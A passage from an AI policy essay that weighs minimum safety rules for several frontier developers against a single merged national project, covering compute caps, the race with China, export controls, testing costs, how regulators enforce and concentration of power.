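On Parrack's figures, an American company under the cap would lose about one month of its lead every ten months. It could absorb that loss for the single year that Dean and Larsen have in mind. Parrack raises the possibilities that China pools its compute while the United States cannot, and that export controls fail. In either case, the company would lose its lead much faster under the same cap, and a six-month lead could disappear in a little over a year.

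The last two rows contain the best argument for a merger over a floor. Each separate company has to keep pace with a pooled Chinese project on its own, whereas a merged company could obey the cap and still stay ahead. The argument weakens if the companies share research while the cap lasts. The table also leaves out that a developer that copies its rivals' published methods and models learns faster than its own compute would allow.

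Amodei's answer is to pair the rules with stricter controls on China. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants Congress to pass three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block China's remote access to data centres. These controls would help keep the first row of the table true. They would not lower the risk from a Chinese system that fails, and they might make an agreement with China harder to reach.

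### How a floor compares with a single project

| | Floor under several developers | Single national project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each company pays for its own tests and safety work | Pays once, but the merger itself is expensive and slow |
| Coverage | Every developer within reach of the law | Every developer that joins, and the law must ban the rest |
| Enforcement | Regulators can compare companies and stop one without stopping the others | Regulators have nothing to compare, and stopping the project stops all frontier work |
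| Concentration of power | Several companies, and a regulator with power over them | One organisation with the most capable AI |

A merged project would save little by paying for required tests only once. If the tests for a generation of models cost $50 million, five companies would spend $250 million and a merged project $50 million. The $200 million difference is about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Avoiding duplicate training runs would save far more, but that would help safety only if the merged project spent the savings on it.

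Neither a single project nor rules for every developer would cover developers abroad without a treaty. At home, a single project also needs someone to stop new companies from forming outside it. That takes a law against private frontier development and the means to detect violations, so a government able to run a single project could probably also enforce minimum safety rules on every developer.

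The enforcement advantage of having several companies is clearest when the regulator has to use its strongest power, which is blocking a model. If it blocks one company's model, the country loses a few months of that company's work while the others continue. Blocking a single project's model would stop all the country's frontier development, and few officials would want to order that during a race with China. A project that knew this would have less reason to fear its regulator.

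A floor also concentrates some power, as Le Pogam's objection implies, because officials who can block a training run could use that power to favour a company or punish a critic. But companies could take the officials to court, and Congress could repeal the law. Splitting a merged project back into competitors would be much harder once one organisation held all the models and chips and employed the people who understood them.
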